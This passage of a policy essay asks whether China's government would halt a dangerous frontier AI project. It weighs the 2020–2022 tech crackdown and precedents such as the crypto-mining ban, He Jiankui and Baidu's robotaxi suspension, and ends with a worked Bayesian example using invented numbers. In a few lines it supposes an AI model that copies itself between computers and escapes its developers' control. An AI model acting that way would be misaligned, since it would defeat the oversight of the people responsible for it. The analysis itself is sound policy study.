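The state's success in earlier crackdowns may also make AI seem less dangerous to officials than it is. *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, in The New York Times, recalls that the Party once saw the internet as a threat to its existence. The Party then tamed it with censorship and tight control of the large internet companies. Officials who remember this may expect to control AI in the same way. But their experience is with people and organisations, which they can find and punish, and the same methods may not work on a program that copies itself between computers. The Party's long habit of looking for threats to its power, however, makes it less likely to underestimate AI.

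If Beijing does crack down on AI, it may well be for a more familiar reason, such as emotional dependence or unemployment. The 2026 rules on AI companions already treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right, according to the University of Cologne. In early 2024, Sheehan's organisers asked Chinese and American policy specialists to rank a list of AI risks, and the Chinese group put unemployment second to last. By 2026, Sheehan found in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of job losses had risen sharply among ordinary people and policy advisers and, as far as he could tell, among high-level officials.

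A crackdown on AI to protect jobs or children would be much more like the crackdowns on tutoring and games. It might limit robotaxis, companion chatbots or dismissals without slowing the training of more capable models.

### Would AI's strategic value outweigh the threat?

Tutoring and games had no military value, so China lost no ground to the United States by cracking down on them. If it stopped its best AI laboratory, its leaders would fear falling far behind. Fortune noted that the 2021 five-year plan had named tutoring and internet platforms among the sectors to regulate or contain. The 2026 plan, by contrast, promotes AI.

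The state also has a stake in the industry it would have to restrain. Zhang describes the government as policymaker, investor, supplier and customer in Chinese AI, and argues that it therefore lacks a strong commitment to strict regulation. She thinks American chip controls have weakened that commitment further. The Jamestown Foundation goes further and says the party-state considers AGI both attainable and necessary. The official documents don't quite support that, but a government could value AI highly without believing in AGI.

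Foreign progress could make Beijing even less willing to hold back. Gwern Branwen, in the thread that Larks reproduced, expected an American AGI to set China racing. The Carnegie Endowment's account of Chinese policy also implies that a large American lead would make China's leaders less likely to tighten control.

Rivalry doesn't always favour development, however. Andy Xie's *The Trojan horse threat behind China’s tutoring and tech crackdown* argued that the state acted against both industries partly because of its rivalry with the United States. He thought they had become powerful enough to destabilise society and Party rule during an existential contest. Harris, Barcay and Raskin's *A Fresh Take on Tech in China* claimed that Beijing considers its own technology companies a bigger rival than the United States. That is surely an exaggeration, but an AI company with a model far ahead of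 the state's own would alarm the leaders for the same reason Ant did.

A second reply is that AI nobody can control has no strategic value. Nonzero made a related point about America, which could lose to China by letting AI throw its society into chaos while China stayed stable. The reply works if leaders are sure that a model is out of control. But leaders usually have to decide under uncertainty, and the reply works much less well if their experts put the chance at 5% or 10% and the model is also the best in the world at finding flaws in American software.

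Strict domestic rules don't settle the matter either. In 2023 Lao Mein argued in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* that they were a poor guide to whether Beijing would accept limits on its AI, just as rules for nuclear power stations are a poor guide to whether a country would give up nuclear weapons. A commenter objected that such rules are definitely a signal. They probably are, but a faint one, since China regulates its nuclear power stations carefully and has still been enlarging its nuclear arsenal for years.

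#### Taking a project over instead of stopping it

Leaders who feared an AI project might not end it. Nonzero suggested that the insecurity that makes Xi restrain AI companies could also lead him to concentrate research in government laboratories. The essay predicted that central control would slow progress, because American AI had benefited from many companies building on one another's work. That may be true, but a slower project in a secret state laboratory could be dangerous, and foreigners would know less about it.

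In the crackdown, the state let Ant's lending business continue but made Ant move it into a new company and share ownership with outside investors, some of them state-owned. An AI founder might lose control of a model in the same way while work on it continued.

#### Did the crackdown help AI?

If China's leaders attacked consumer internet companies partly to move money and engineers into strategic industries, the crackdown is evidence of technological ambition. The Wire China described the huge investments in AI that followed as part of a long pattern of shifts in the government's approach to technology.

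But there is better evidence for the intention than for the effect. Sheehan said in 2025 that total venture capital investment in China had fallen every year since 2021, and that it was falling even in AI. AI start-ups have since raised large sums, but only in 2026, after DeepSeek's success, so the crackdown can hardly explain much of that funding. The leaders seem to have made private money scarcer for AI companies for several years.

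### How Beijing has handled other dangers

Beijing has also had to weigh control against growth or technology in cases other than tutoring and games, and several of these are at least as relevant to AI.

| Case | What prompted the state | Strategic value | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining, 2021 | financial risk, electricity use | low | banned it; some miners went into hiding |
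| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | a scientist's announcement | high for the field, low for this use | imprisoned the scientist, then changed the law |
| Zero-COVID, 2020–2022 | an epidemic | none | locked down cities, then stopped abruptly |
| Chips, since the 1990s | dependence on foreign suppliers | very high | kept paying despite failures |
| Robotaxis, 2026 | cars that stopped in traffic | fairly high | suspended new permits, then resumed them in some cities |

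Cryptocurrency mines look the most like AI data centres, since both are buildings full of specialised chips that use a lot of power. Officials ordered the mines to close in mid-2021, and within weeks China's recorded share of the world's mining fell from almost half to nearly nothing. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that the share was back to about a fifth by early 2022, because some miners had carried on in secret. A frontier training run would be harder to hide, since it needs many more chips in one place. But the state had no use for mining, so the mining ban is a weak precedent for the same reason the tutoring ban is.

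He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison, and implanting an edited embryo has been a crime in China since March 2021. The state kept supporting gene editing in general. Investigators found that He had forged an ethics approval. Chinese companies now have to send AI research projects to ethics committees, and a determined founder might get around them too.

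The zero-COVID policy shows how much economic damage the leaders will accept for a goal Xi has made his own. In Zhang's account, local officials suppressed the first warnings of the outbreak. The leaders then kept the policy for almost three years, long after most countries had reopened, and dropped it within weeks in December 2022. If China handled dangerous AI the same way, it would start late and act harshly, and might lift its restrictions before anyone had solved the problem.

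Beijing's handling of chips shows how it treats a technology it considers essential. Eva_B's post describes a series of expensive disappointments, starting with two state projects in the 1990s. In the summer of 2022 the government investigated several senior officials in charge of its chip investments, and in early 2023 it began concentrating support on a few promising companies. Eva_B read this as a sign that the leaders were giving up on earlier strategies and had other priorities. The government has since invested heavily in chips again. So even a crackdown in a strategic industry can be a way to get better results from it.

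The robotaxi case is the closest to frontier AI because it concerns an AI product in an industry that the state promotes and in which American companies compete. In March 2026 dozens of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, stranding passengers and blocking traffic. According to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), the authorities then stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles, and three agencies summoned officials from the cities with robotaxis or pilot schemes. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* reports that some cities are granting permits again. One of the first went to Momenta, for trials in Shenzhen.

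Beijing would probably respond to a visible accident with a frontier model much as it did to the robotaxi failures, with a quick pause, a review and a return to business. The pause might be longer if people died. But the robotaxis failed in public. He Jiankui's case is the better guide to a danger that develops inside a laboratory, and there the state acted only after the twins had been born.

### An example with invented numbers

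Bayes' rule gives a way to check how much the crackdown should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone starts out 30% sure that Beijing would halt a dangerous AI project. Suppose also that a state that would halt one had an 80% chance of carrying out something like the 2020–2022 crackdown, and that a state that would not had a 60% chance. All these numbers are invented. The new estimate is:

(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.24 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 36%

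The crackdown raises the estimate by only six percentage points, because both kinds of state were fairly likely to carry it out.

Next comes the softening of the AI rules in 2023. Suppose it was half as likely from a state that would halt a dangerous project as from one that would not. The 0.24 on the first side then becomes 0.12, while the 0.42 on the other side stays the same:

0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.42) ≈ 22%

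Together, the two pieces of evidence make this person less confident that China will show restraint. The table shows how the final estimate changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed.

| Changed input | Final estimate |
|---|---|
| none | 22% |
| starting estimate of 10% | 7% |
| starting estimate of 50% | 40% |
| crackdown 40% likely from a state that would not halt the project | 30% |
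| crackdown 80% likely from a state that would not halt the project | 18% |
| softer rules equally likely from both kinds of state | 36% |
| softer rules a quarter as likely from a state that would halt the project | 13% |

The starting estimate affects the result most. Moving it between 10% and 50% changes the result by 33 percentage points, while varying the assumptions about the softening changes it by about 24 and varying those about the crackdown by only 12. The ranges are a matter of judgement, but it is hard to find reasonable ones that make the crackdown decisive. Studying the tutoring ban will therefore not settle a disagreement about Beijing's attitude to AI.

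The crackdown would be stronger evidence of restraint if a state unwilling to halt dangerous AI would rarely have done such a thing. If such a state had a 20% chance of cracking down, instead of 60%, and a state willing to halt dangerous AI had an 80% chance, the crackdown alone would raise the estimated chance that China is willing from 30% to 63%. But a government determined to win a technological contest had its own reason to attack games and shopping apps, which were using up engineers and capital. If that kind of government had an 80% chance of cracking down, against 60% for one willing to halt dangerous AI, the crackdown would lower the estimate from 30% to 24%. So whether the crackdown raises or lowers the estimate depends on why it happened, which remains unclear.

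The softening of the AI rules may deserve less weight than it gets here. Officials relaxed them when the economy was weak and ChatGPT had just shown how far behind China was. The clauses they removed mostly concerned censorship and paperwork. A government could drop those clauses and still intend to stop a model that escaped its developers' control.

Chinese officials closed more than 100,000 tutoring companies in less than a year, which shows that the state has the capacity to close a handful of AI laboratories. But the crackdown doesn't show whether officials would notice a dangerous model before it did serious harm, or whether they would then shut the project down or move it into a state laboratory.
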